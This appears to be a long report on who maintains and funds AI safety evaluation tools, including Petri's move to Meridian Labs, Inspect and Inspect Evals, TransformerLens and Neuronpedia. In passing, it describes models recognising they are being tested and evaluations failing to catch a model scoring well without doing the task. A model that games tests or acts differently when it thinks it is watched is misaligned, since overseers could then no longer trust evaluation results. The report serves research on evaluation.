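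Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. The filter and more realistic seeds together reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But the changes also hid some temptations so well that a few models never noticed them. A low score for misbehaviour can therefore mean that the target resisted the temptation or that it missed it, and someone has to read the transcript to find out which.

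In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. People at Meridian already knew Inspect, the software Petri runs on. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* identifies JJ Allaire as the creator of Inspect and a founder of Meridian. Meridian had also worked with UK AISI to build Scout, a program for analysing evaluation transcripts, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026).

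Version 3.0, released with the move, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can change one without rewriting the other. An add-on called Dish tests a model inside the software that customers use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists support for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The target gets the software's real instructions and tools rather than ones the auditor invents, which should make the test harder to recognise. Dish also gives Meridian more to maintain, because each of the three companies can change its coding agent at any time.

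### What Meridian received

The code has moved to Meridian Labs' own repository. PyPI's *recent updates for inspect-petri* (2026) dates version 3.0.0 to 4 April, about a month before the announcement, and version 3.0.2 to 21 April. Meridian records the migration from the old repository under 3.0.2, and version 3.0.9 came from the new one. Meridian also keeps Petri 2.0 there on a separate branch for anyone whose programs do not work with the new version. Meridian therefore controls the official copy and can publish new versions without asking Anthropic, which gives it more control than Gym's volunteers had before they forked Gym.

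Petri kept its name, although the package is now called `inspect-petri`. Users could also find the project's new pages through *Inspect Extensions*, UK AISI's catalogue of Inspect add-ons, which listed Petri under Anthropic in February 2026 and linked to Meridian's pages by June.

It is much less clear whether any staff or money moved. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention either. At least one person worked on both versions, since the author address on the first four releases of version 3 belongs to Kai Fronsdal, the first author of the original Petri. The documentation now describes Petri as a collaboration between Meridian and the UK AISI Red Team, and credits Anthropic's alignment team with the original work. Anthropic's engineers may still send in pull requests, but the company is no longer a named partner.

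Bloom, a related tool, is a more confusing case. It takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios for it and measures how often the behaviour occurs, whereas Petri tries many situations and looks for any kind of trouble. Anthropic released Bloom with tests of four behaviours on 16 models, and says the tests took only a few days to make. Meridian Labs now publishes *Petri Bloom*, which it describes as an implementation of Bloom on top of Petri. PyPI's *recent updates for petri-bloom* (2026) lists three releases in two days in April 2026, starting at version 0.2.0.

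Anthropic's announcement still calls Bloom "our other open-source alignment tool" and describes only Petri as changing hands. According to the website Useful Machines, Meridian says that Bloom moved too. Meridian maintains a working version of Bloom, but it's uncertain whether Anthropic has given up the original. Meridian's own documentation still sends researchers who want to cite Bloom to the old repository.

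Neither the announcement nor Petri's documentation names Meridian's funders or describes its board. The tools seem to depend on a small group. Allaire's PyPI account lists 15 projects, including Petri, Petri Bloom, Dish, Scout, Inspect and Inspect Evals. Other people may have the same publishing rights, so work would not necessarily stop if Allaire left. But users need to know who could take over and who pays the salaries, as well as whether the nonprofit is independent of Anthropic.

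### When a developer tests its own models

In Anthropic's first published comparison with Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 tied for first place with GPT-5.2. Both results could be accurate, but Anthropic published the tool used to test its own models. It also warned that the comparison was less precise because Sonnet 4.5 often said it might be in a test.

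For the January comparison it also reduced its own models' influence on the scores. Two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran all 181 seeds, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored every transcript. This gave 1,086 scores per target, so a judge biased towards its own developer's models would have supplied only a third of the scores.

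Using several judges does not correct for the choice of scenarios, however. Anthropic advises readers to compare models with each other and not to read much into the absolute scores, because these depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could provoke a given behaviour. The choice of scenarios can also change which model ranks as safer, even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of scenarios about deception and 40% of those about flattery, while model B misbehaves in 20% and 10%. On a test with 80 deception scenarios and 20 flattery scenarios, A misbehaves 16 times and B 18 times, so A looks safer. With 50 of each, A misbehaves 25 times and B 15 times, so B looks safer.

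Anthropic has also used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If its researchers correct the faults that Petri finds before they release a model, Claude should have especially few of the faults that Petri can detect. This is a good use of a test, but it tilts the comparison in Claude's favor when a competitor has prepared its model with different tests, even if Anthropic's staff are scrupulously fair.

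Scenarios and instructions can also affect the results in less obvious ways. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which calls Petri a leading tool for automated evaluation, examines how the rate of a behaviour changes when the auditor is given outside material. Its main conclusion is that the results can be sensitive to this material. A maintainer who adds background reading for the auditor might therefore change the scores without meaning to help any company.

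### Does a neutral owner solve the problem?

Anthropic argues that the transfer will keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so people across the industry and beyond will see its results as neutral and credible. The company compares the move to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

Petri is not quite comparable to a connection protocol. Companies mainly need a protocol to stay open and stable, but with a test like Petri they also need to trust the maintainer's judgement about what counts as bad behaviour. This makes neutral governance more valuable for Petri than for a protocol, but also harder to achieve.

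Neutral ownership removes one obstacle, because Google or OpenAI can now propose a seed, or object to the wording of a scoring rule, without asking a competitor to approve it. Anthropic can no longer change the official scoring rules on its own if it dislikes a result. A government institute can also help develop the tool without appearing to endorse one company's view of its own products.

But Meridian inherited most of Anthropic's choices. Petri 2.0 had 181 seeds and 38 default dimensions, and the current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, so Meridian has probably kept most of the old material. Petri's example commands still use one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge, with an OpenAI model as the target. Users can choose any models, but many start by copying the example. An example with three judges from different companies, as in Anthropic's January comparison,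 would be more neutral.

Outsiders can check the quality of the test themselves. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports an independent check of Petri 2.0, the version Anthropic developed. The researchers ran it on models on their own computers, ten times for each combination. They found that at least one of the 38 dimensions could serve as a reliable safety score, for example by distinguishing a normal model from one whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Some others failed, in certain cases because they measured something unrelated to safety. The researchers could do this while Anthropic owned Petri because the code was open. Openness may therefore do as much as the transfer did for Petri's credibility with technically able readers. Ownership probably matters more to people who will never run the tool, such as a minister or a journalist who sees only the ranking.

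The transfer could also weaken Anthropic's reasons to invest in Petri, and outsiders may not replace that investment. Chip makers needed PyTorch to run on their products, but few companies have a comparable reason to improve Petri. A better version might expose embarrassing faults in their own models, and a well-known tool helps a company less with hiring when somebody else owns it.

Anthropic uses Petri itself, which is a reason to expect some continued help. But the company also has internal auditing tools, and it modelled Petri's realism filter on a design from them. It could put its best new ideas into the internal tools and let Petri fall behind. Users would have trouble noticing because Petri would still work.

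Outside demand for these tools may grow. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The evaluators will need tools, and a test owned by the company they are examining would be an awkward choice. That gives them a reason to contribute to Petri, if they have the staff.

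Anthropic's update also sets out a useful standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it for money or operations. Meridian makes tools and doesn't certify models, so the standard does not strictly apply to it. But if one developer paid for half of Meridian's engineers, Meridian would know that a scoring rule that hurt that developer's models could lose it the funding, even if the developer never made a threat. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the independence of outside evaluators more widely. A nonprofit can reduce the problem by taking money from several developers and from people who don't sell models. Publishing the amounts would let users judge for themselves, which they can't do from Petri's documentation.

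### The tools OpenAI kept

OpenAI has released several safety and interpretability tools without moving them to another organisation. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it.

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of environments built on Gym in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal safely, for instance without driving through hazards. OpenAI later marked the repository as an archive and told users to expect no updates. Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, the unmaintained package that also held back Gymnasium. In 2023, researchers at Peking University published Safety-Gymnasium, which rebuilt the environments on newer software and added others. As with Gym, people outside OpenAI built the successor and had to give it a new name.

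OpenAI's Microscope, a website launched in 2020, showed pictures of what activates each neuron in eight well-known image-recognition models. The models were finished, so the pictures did not need frequent updates, but users needed OpenAI to keep the website running. Lucid, the library for making such pictures, was open source but supports only the first version of TensorFlow. An outside developer wrote a PyTorch version, Lucent, which let people make new pictures, but a paper's links to Microscope pages still depend on OpenAI's server.

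Transformer Debugger is the easiest of these tools to misjudge by its activity. OpenAI's Superalignment team released it in March 2024 so that researchers could investigate why a small language model produced one word rather than another, and switch off parts of the model to see what changed. The debugger was meant for the narrow purpose of studying small models such as GPT-2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public and fixed. Even though OpenAI dissolved the team two months after the release, a quiet repository may only mean that the work is finished, if the tool still installs and gives correct answers. An unrepaired fault that stops people from using it would be a better sign of abandonment.

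Evals, which OpenAI released alongside GPT-4 in 2023, can't be finished in the same sense, because its framework and public collection of tests both need updating as models gain abilities and their interfaces change. OpenAI invited outsiders to contribute tests, and later let customers run evaluations on its own platform. The hosted version requires no installation, but a laboratory that builds its tests there can keep using them only as long as OpenAI allows it, much as Neptune's customers depended on Neptune. Tests in the public collection can be moved to another framework.

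Petri's transfer compares well with these cases. Its users have an active maintainer, the old version and clear directions to the new one. They did not have to wait for an outsider to notice that the company had stopped maintaining the tool.

### The models the tools depend on

A new owner can repair Petri's code but still depends on companies to keep their models available. A full test takes 5,100 turns if all of Petri's 170 seeds run to the 30-turn limit. Each turn needs at least one reply from the auditor and one from the target, so a laboratory may send more than 10,000 requests to models on other people's computers.

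The companies that run these models can interrupt the work without meaning to. Petri's auditor could once write the opening words of the target's reply. This technique, called prefilling, can reveal what a model does after it has started to comply, but Petri now turns it off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it. Meridian also had to change how Petri describes its invented tools, since some of Google's and xAI's models rejected the old format. Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests, according to Petri's documentation, which is a risk for anyone testing how models respond to them.

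Judge models can also refuse to score a transcript. A refusal used to crash that part of the test. Since version 3.0.6, Petri saves the transcript and leaves the score blank. This is better than losing the transcript, but judges are presumably most likely to refuse the worst transcripts. If a researcher averages only the remaining scores, the target model could look safer than it is.

Research is interrupted most completely when a developer retires a tool. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would withdraw its Codex models, which wrote computer code. (The company has since reused the name for its coding agent.) Researchers had built many experiments on Codex and objected that nobody would be able to repeat them. OpenAI then offered continued access through a programme for researchers. This allowed some projects to continue, but scientists who wanted to check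 a published result about Codex now had to apply to OpenAI for access.

Anthropic's 60 days' notice is a clear improvement on that. In November 2025 the company also promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so it could make a retired Claude model available again. But the promise doesn't give outsiders a right to run retired models, so it doesn't ensure that researchers can repeat their experiments on them.

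For Petri, losing a judge model can be worse than losing a target model. Researchers still have the old transcripts and scores after a company retires a target, but they need the same judge to score next year's models in the same way as last year's. If they kept the old transcripts, they could rescore them with a new judge. Losing an auditor model is harder to repair because the auditor shaped the conversations, and a different one would have generated different questions for the target.

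Researchers can avoid much of this by using models whose weights they can download, as the independent check of Petri 2.0 did. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are one option, and no company can take back a copy that a laboratory has saved. But Petri's developers reported that the auditor's ability limits what the test can uncover, and the strongest models are available only from the companies that sell them. A laboratory could use a hosted auditor to look for new faults and a saved model to measure known ones in the same way every year.

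## How dependable are tools maintained by government institutes?

Petri runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute released to the public in May 2024. Meridian Labs therefore depends on a British government body, even if it controls all of Petri's own code. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It sells no models, and the department publishes its budget several years ahead. Even so, in September 2025 the team maintaining the institute's shared collection of tests had to ask private donors for $50,000.

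### A framework and a collection of tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses a small example to explain the three components of an evaluation. The dataset holds the questions and the expected answers. In one question, Chloe moves some boots from a bathtub to a pantry after Jackson has left, and the model has to say where the boots were originally. The solvers put the question to the model, here by prompting it to reason step by step, collecting its answer and then having it criticise that answer. The scorer uses a second model to check whether the reply matches "bathtub", because the reply may be several sentences long. To run the same test on another company's model, the researcher changes the model's name in the command.

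Inspect Evals is a separate project that collects tests designed by other researchers and rewritten by contributors to run in Inspect. The tests include hard science questions, hacking challenges and requests that a safe model should refuse. Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, says the arrangement is "pretty confusing" because the two projects have similar names but different teams.

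The institute owns Inspect and publishes it under the open-source MIT licence. JJ Allaire, now at Meridian Labs, was an institute employee leading Inspect's development when he wrote *Case Study* (2024) for the industry body OpenUK. He explained that the institute chose an open licence to build trust and encourage wide participation, and that openness also helped it influence the standards others follow. At least 240 people have contributed to Inspect.

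Responsibility for Inspect Evals is more divided. The institute started it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. From January 2025 the UK institute paid Arcadia to maintain the collection. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). That package page still lists the institute as the author but does not identify who pays Generality Labs.

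### Why evaluators share the same software

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure "sandboxes", sealed-off computers where a model can run code without doing damage. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, built its platform for running large evaluations on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect. UK AISI quotes a METR engineer calling Inspect "absolutely central". Other governments' institutes use it too.

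The shared tests also save organisations from duplicating each other's work. Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations used to write their own private versions of the same published test, which nobody else reviewed. Rewriting a test properly takes weeks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia organised volunteers into five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan for review, built the test and swapped it with a partner for checking. Anyone can then run the finished test with a single command. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals.

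Abbas and colleagues warn, however, that such collections could become "single points of failure" and spread errors through the whole field if everyone uses the same version. Their main safeguard is to run a strong model on the new version and check that its score is within 5% of the published result. Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often use a random sample, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the questions.

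A sample that small can miss a serious fault. Suppose a test has 500 questions, the published score is 70%, and a contributor checks 50 questions. The standard error, the typical difference that chance alone produces, is about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. If the permitted difference is five points, a perfectly correct version would fail the check about four times in ten. A version with a fault that cost the model five points would pass about as often. Contributors have to investigate when the scores differ, and maintainers also read the logs, which should catch some of these faults. But Abbas and colleagues found that differences were fairly common for an innocent reason, because the designers of a test often don't publish the exact settings they used.

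Wide use also helps maintainers find mistakes, as long as someone has time to read users' reports. An engineer at the institute said that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in developing Inspect itself.

### The funding squeeze of September 2025

Arcadia did not have enough of that time. Its engineers had promised to answer a new pull request within three days, follow up within 24 hours, and respond to a reported fault within three days. Users had complained about slow replies, and some well-known organisations occasionally needed help within a day. The number of users and contributors had been rising since January.

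In a request on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, Arcadia Impact said it had asked the institute to pay for 3.0 full-time equivalents (FTE) from September to November, up from 1.5. Instead, Arcadia's capacity fell to 1.2 FTE. It attributed the drop to limits on the institute's budget and a new requirement to include value-added tax (VAT), a 20% sales tax, in the contract price.

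The tax could account for the whole cut, since taking 20% from 1.5 FTE leaves exactly 1.2. The budget limits would then explain why Arcadia didn't get the extra 1.5 FTE it had requested. If so, the cut could have happened without anyone at the institute deciding that Inspect Evals deserved less maintenance. The institute could have spent the same amount and got a fifth less work, with the difference going back to the government as tax.

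Arcadia calculated from past data that its engineers needed at least 68 hours to meet their response times more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. These are evidently weekly figures, because 1.2 people working 37.5 hours each make 45 hours. The earlier 1.5 full-time equivalents would have provided about 56 hours, so the team was probably too small even before the cut. The estimate of 68 hours also left out urgent requests and any further growth.

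Fewer hours would also have delayed less visible work. In September, six people at the institute and two at CAISI sent Arcadia detailed feedback. Some users did not trust the tests and ran their own checks, recreating the duplicated work that the collection was supposed to end. Some tests crashed. Others kept running with a badly configured tool, or did not detect that the model had found a way to score well without doing the task. An update to software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had stopped some tests from running. Arcadia warned that such updates could also change how a test worked without anybody noticing. A team that barely has time to answer messages won't find faults like these unless a user reports them.

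The contract was worth £53,000 for the three months. Arcadia asked donors for another $50,000, which would bring its budget to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 full-time equivalent staff. It said that without the money it would have to cut either its engineers or the managers who directed them, and that cutting the engineers would essentially stop most reviews and repairs. It had already been paying some contractors out of its own funds.

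The staffing plan was also fragile because five of its six people worked part-time. Two of the engineers lived in Sydney and one in Melbourne. One had a full-time job at a bank, another was studying for a degree, and a third was also working for Anthropic. Such a team can hire good people cheaply for a few hours a week, but it could lose much of its capacity when someone's other job gets busy.

Arcadia got the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a grant budget Manifund had given him, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Other donors on Manifund had given the rest. Hobbhahn thought the project was clearly valuable enough for a large funder to give it hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

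They had good reason to say so. Nanda said that evaluations were not his field and that he was relying partly on endorsements from the project's users. Hobbhahn knew the work well, but he ran an organisation that had just committed to using Inspect for its own evaluations. Like the people who rescued tools in Avelino and colleagues' study, he was a user protecting something he needed. Such donations can cover a three-month gap, but a maintainer cannot hire permanent staff on the chance that a few individuals will donate again next quarter.

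The institute could easily have afforded the $50,000 difference, which was about £37,000, or less than 0.06% of its £66 million budget that year. The main difficulty was therefore how it divided its money. Its staff had a more pressing need for Inspect, which runs many of their own evaluations. One member of the cyber team, writing in support of Arcadia, said that Inspect Evals made it easy to run public tests, "which we used to do" quite a bit in an earlier team. Others at the institute still relied on the collection for their research, but it was easier to leave its maintenance to an outside contractor.

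### From one package to a register

Inspect Evals stopped accepting new tests into its collection on 8 May 2026. Researchers now keep the code for a test in their own repository and send the project a short file with its location. The project lists the test in a public register, with installation instructions. The 120 or so tests already in the collection stay there, and users can run them as before.

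Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the change to growth and does not mention money. The collection started as a few examples and grew too large to fit comfortably in one package. If one test works only with version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, a researcher normally can't install both versions side by side, so the maintainers have to rewrite or drop one of the tests. Locking each test to specific versions would make its results easier to reproduce but would make such conflicts more common. With separate packages, a researcher can install each test with the versions it needs. Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of computers, had abandoned its single collection for similar reasons.

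More money would not have removed these conflicts, though more engineers could have repaired more of them. The other problem the project cited, slow reviews, depended much more on staff. Contributors had to wait while maintainers checked each test, and the checks had become too slow and demanding to impose on everyone. The collection had grown from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 120, and Arcadia had been short of reviewers from the start of that growth. A team three times the size might have kept up for longer. Growth would probably have made the register necessary eventually, and the shortage of money probably made it necessary earlier.

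The project now runs only minimal checks on tests outside the collection. A test must use Inspect, mark its tasks in the standard way, include a standard configuration file and fix the versions of any outside data. Most further checks, some of which AI agents can carry out, inform users about a test's quality but don't keep it off the register.

The register solves the central team's maintenance problem partly by making researchers responsible for keeping their own tests running. Arcadia had told donors that without Inspect Evals people would have to use "unmaintained research code" from many separate repositories. A researcher who writes a test for a paper may have no time to repair it two years later, but the register will still direct people to it. Generality Labs provides a template to help researchers build tests well, which should reduce the number of early faults but doesn't ensure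 that they will stay interested in maintaining them.

By late November 2026 the project had also stopped accepting pull requests from anyone it had not approved beforehand. Others can report a fault and upload logs that show it, and the maintainers then decide how serious it is. The maintainers give no reason for the rule on the package page. A likely reason is that they lack time to review strangers' code, particularly now that an AI agent can write a plausible fix much faster than a person can check it. Funding and growth could both have contributed to that lack of time.

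The rule may make the project harder to rescue later. In 2025 a newcomer could submit a small fix, get comments within a few days and gradually learn how the collection worked. One volunteer who wrote in support of Arcadia had made six pull requests, and the maintainers helped finish all of them. Avelino and colleagues found that past contributors often take over neglected projects. Under the rule, fewer outsiders would have that experience if Generality Labs lost its funding.

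### What the institute's budget guarantees

The institute has much more secure funding than its contractor had. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research plans up to 2029/30, which give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27. That makes £240 million over four years, the sum Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported earlier that year. No company in the earlier cases gave users similar advance information about funding. Mozilla's developers could not look up their budget for 2023, and Chainer's users got no advance notice.

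DSIT's promise is limited, however. The plan cut the institute's funding by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then kept it flat. At 2% inflation, the £60 million would buy about 6% less in the last year than in the first. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", but says its figures are only a guide because it may move money between years or take it away from work that is not producing results. The plan does not budget separately for Inspect, so managers could stop maintaining it and still spend the institute's money as planned.

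HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced an additional £120 million for the institute. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that this was part of the Budget on 28 October. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have about £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. The UK AI Security Institute website still gives the institute's funding as £66 million a year.

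The Treasury wants the new money to pay for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. Inspect could benefit indirectly, because more testing means more use of the framework and more reasons to repair it. But the announcement doesn't mention shared software, and Inspect Evals was short of money even when the institute had £66 million.

Government purchasing rules explain some of this gap. A department can know its budget for four years and still buy maintenance three months at a time. Arcadia's contract for September to November did not guarantee funding for December, so its managers had to look for new money while supervising repairs. They also had to accept a change in tax treatment unrelated to the quality of their work. The institute had been paying them only since January, so they had no long record from which to predict the next contract.

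A longer contract would have prevented much of the trouble at little cost. With a one-year contract and several months' notice of any cut, Arcadia would have had time to find another sponsor before its engineers fell behind. Maintenance cost £53,000 a quarter, or £212,000 a year, about 0.3% of the institute's budget. The institute might reasonably hesitate to commit for four years, since the collection's usefulness could change as models improve.

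### When a government changes its priorities

A public institute can also lose interest in a tool when ministers change the institute's purpose. In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Improve the News' *UK* summarises supporters' argument that security had always been one of the institute's main concerns. A researcher who depended on Inspect to study, for example, whether models flatter their users might have worried that such work would no longer fall within the institute's remit.

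Inspect's maintenance continued as usual. Its maintainers published nine versions that month, including one on the day of the change, according to the UK AI Security Institute's release history. From May 2024 to September 2026, they never went more than 19 days without publishing one. The institute still lists alignment among its research areas. A framework like Inspect is fairly safe from such changes because researchers can use the same code to test a model's hacking skills or its honesty. The collection of tests is more exposed, since managers could pay for repairs to the cyber tests and not the others.

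In the United States, politics has influenced a public testing tool more visibly. Dioptra belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that also houses CAISI. Researchers use it to test how well machine-learning models withstand attacks, such as small changes to a picture that make a model misidentify it. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) explains that the design is modular, so researchers can replace the dataset, model, attack or defence without changing the rest of the experiment. They can then check whether a defence that stops one attack also stops another.

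NIST had been developing Dioptra in public since 2022 but kept it in an early test version until 26 July 2024. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, the release that day was tied to President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required NIST to help with testing AI models, and the agency published Dioptra with new guidance on the order's 270th day. A political deadline can give managers a reason to finish a tool. But an executive order is a weak basis for long-term maintenance because the next president can cancel it, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025.

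Dioptra outlasted the order, and its PyPI page still offers version 1.0.0 and describes development as continuing, but its official description seems to have changed. In September 2024, NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* described a tool for assessing and tracking "identified AI risks". A later copy of the project's front page, NIST's *Dioptra*, replaces the last words with "potential benefits and negative consequences". The copy is on an unofficial site, and new wording doesn't show that anybody changed the code. Still, the change suggests that the staff of a public tool may have to describe their work in terms that suit the current government, and such pressure could later affect which features they can build.

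A company's managers can change its priorities too, usually with less public argument. The main difference is that companies can drop a tool at any time, whereas governments tend to make large changes after elections and in budgets, so users can see when the risk is greatest. The history of Dioptra and Inspect also suggests that engineers can continue their work when leaders change direction.

### Who could take over Inspect?

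If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, several organisations would have a reason to continue the work and people able to do it. METR's engineers already contribute to the framework. Apollo would otherwise have to build a replacement for the software it gave up. Meridian Labs has Inspect's creator and several tools that cannot run without the framework. MXNet had no such organisation to take over when its main contributors left.

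They would still need the institute's cooperation to keep Inspect's users together. The code is in a UK government GitHub account, and the documentation is at the institute's web address. Allaire could probably keep publishing under the existing package name through his PyPI account. But the institute would have to transfer the repository, or at least direct users to a new one, as OpenAI did for Gym. The institute has no obvious commercial reason to refuse, but civil servants might need months to approve the transfer of a public asset.

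A successor would also need to know how to run evaluations safely on a large scale, and the institute has begun to document this in its Engineering Playbook. One of the playbook's five sections covers Inspect, and another covers isolating tests, with stronger barriers for more dangerous work. A third describes the software between researchers and the companies whose models they test, which records every request and controls costs. The other two cover the computers and data researchers need every day, and how to use supercomputers to run the largest models with public weights.

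The Playbook preserves some of the knowledge that usually disappears when a team breaks up. Other evaluators can already use it to build their own systems, which would make them less vulnerable if the institute's support ended. But the institute has not released all the code behind these systems, and the Playbook links only to the public code. An organisation with a few engineers would have to build the missing parts itself and find the money for the computers to run them.

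## How dependable are alignment tools kept by volunteers and small nonprofits?

Inspect belongs to a government institute, but Anthony Duong, a programmer on month-long grants, wrote some of its code. He asked donors on Manifund, where Arcadia also raised money, to pay him to work on Inspect full-time. He said that replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month. Marius Hobbhahn, who also contributed to the bridge funding for Inspect Evals, gave him $10,000 for one month. After that month went well, Hobbhahn gave him another $10,000 for the next while they discussed longer-term funding.

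Duong had still not received that funding when he posted an update seven months into the work, and he had gone unpaid for five of those months. By then maintainers had merged 56 of his pull requests, including 28 into Inspect and 25 into Inspect Evals, and Meridian Labs had based parts of two packages on his code. The $20,000 averages less than $2,900 a month over the seven months, about a fifth of the salary he had hoped to replace. He was asking for another $10,000 to cover one more month.

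Month-long grants let donors try out a new developer cheaply and stop if it goes badly. They work less well for maintaining the tool, because a developer with four weeks' pay has little reason to start a repair that needs six months.

### TransformerLens, four maintainers in four years

TransformerLens is a library for studying how a language model produces its answers. It records a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer, and lets researchers change them as the model runs to see how the output changes.

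Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022. According to its project page, he had left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research and was frustrated by the public tools. The interface of Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, inspired much of his design. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, maintained the library next, and in March 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes starting part-time in April and finding many pull requests that had been waiting for quite some time. He and other contributors cleared the backlog within a month, merging about 30 pull requests from around 20 people.

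The latest change came in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the two had worked together in an earlier job. Larson had followed the project since the previous summer and contributed since the autumn. Meyer helped finish the new version.

These handovers went well, but the last two depended on who the outgoing maintainer happened to know. Bloom raised the idea in a chat with Meyer, and Meyer had introduced a former colleague to the project. If Meyer had known nobody suitable, TransformerLens could have been left without a main developer during its largest rewrite.

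Few people were working on TransformerLens. In a February 2025 snapshot from Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, Meyer had opened four of six consecutive pull requests and his mentee, Fabian, had opened the other two. Six pull requests are a small sample, but the grant that followed also paid for only these two people. Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding* lists $10,000 for Meyer and $3,000 for Fabian for two months. Nanda suggested the application and funded it, disclosing that he had created the library and that his own projects would benefit. More than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens at the time, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research.

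Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", apparently 2025, but did not name the funder. He stepped back soon afterwards. Larson's announcement gives no reason for this, so it may have been unrelated to the funding running out. The announcement also doesn't mention any sponsor for the work since.

The grant paid for a change that should make TransformerLens easier to maintain. Previously, developers had to rebuild every new type of model inside the library, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs the original code from Hugging Face instead. A short adapter for each type of model translates the names of the model's parts into a common set, so researchers can use the same commands on all of them. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 types of model, up from roughly two dozen families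 at the time of version 2.0.

AI agents now write some of these adapters. In a summer 2026 copy of TransformerLens' code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, one pull request adds more than ten model types and lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author of each addition. The work also uncovered an old fault in the library, which read a setting for how some models track word order but never applied it, and so reconstructed their attention calculations incorrectly.

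The developers tested some of these adapters only on tiny versions of the models. They marked the full-sized versions as unverified because checking them requires larger computers. AI can therefore help a small project that has too few programmers, but the project may still lack the hardware to test its code.

### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can look up what a part of a model responds to, and strengthen or weaken that part to see how the model's answers change. Many of its entries come from sparse autoencoders, which are programs that split a model's activations into simpler "features". SAELens is a library for training and using sparse autoencoders.

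Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, launched Neuronpedia in 2023, and it became a game in which players explained what GPT-2's neurons responded to. Lin (2025) says in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players supplied more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, Lin dropped the game and began building tools for researchers.

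Lin's grants ran out at about the same time. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* records that by 9 February 2024 he was paying for the site himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, user support and fundraising. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, including about $90,000 for taxes. Each month he expected to spend $3,000–5,000 on servers and similar costs, $3,000 on contractors and other help, and $5,000–7,000 on living costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to reduce risks from AI and other catastrophes, later supported him, but the site survived until then because he could afford to pay for it.

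SAELens and Neuronpedia are now part of the same organisation, Decode Research. The SAELens repository lists 58 contributors, but *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names only David Chanin as actively developing it. He is one of four authors in the recommended citation for *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024). Of the other three, Duong went on to work on Inspect, and Bloom now runs a team at the UK AI Security Institute that studies the inside of models.

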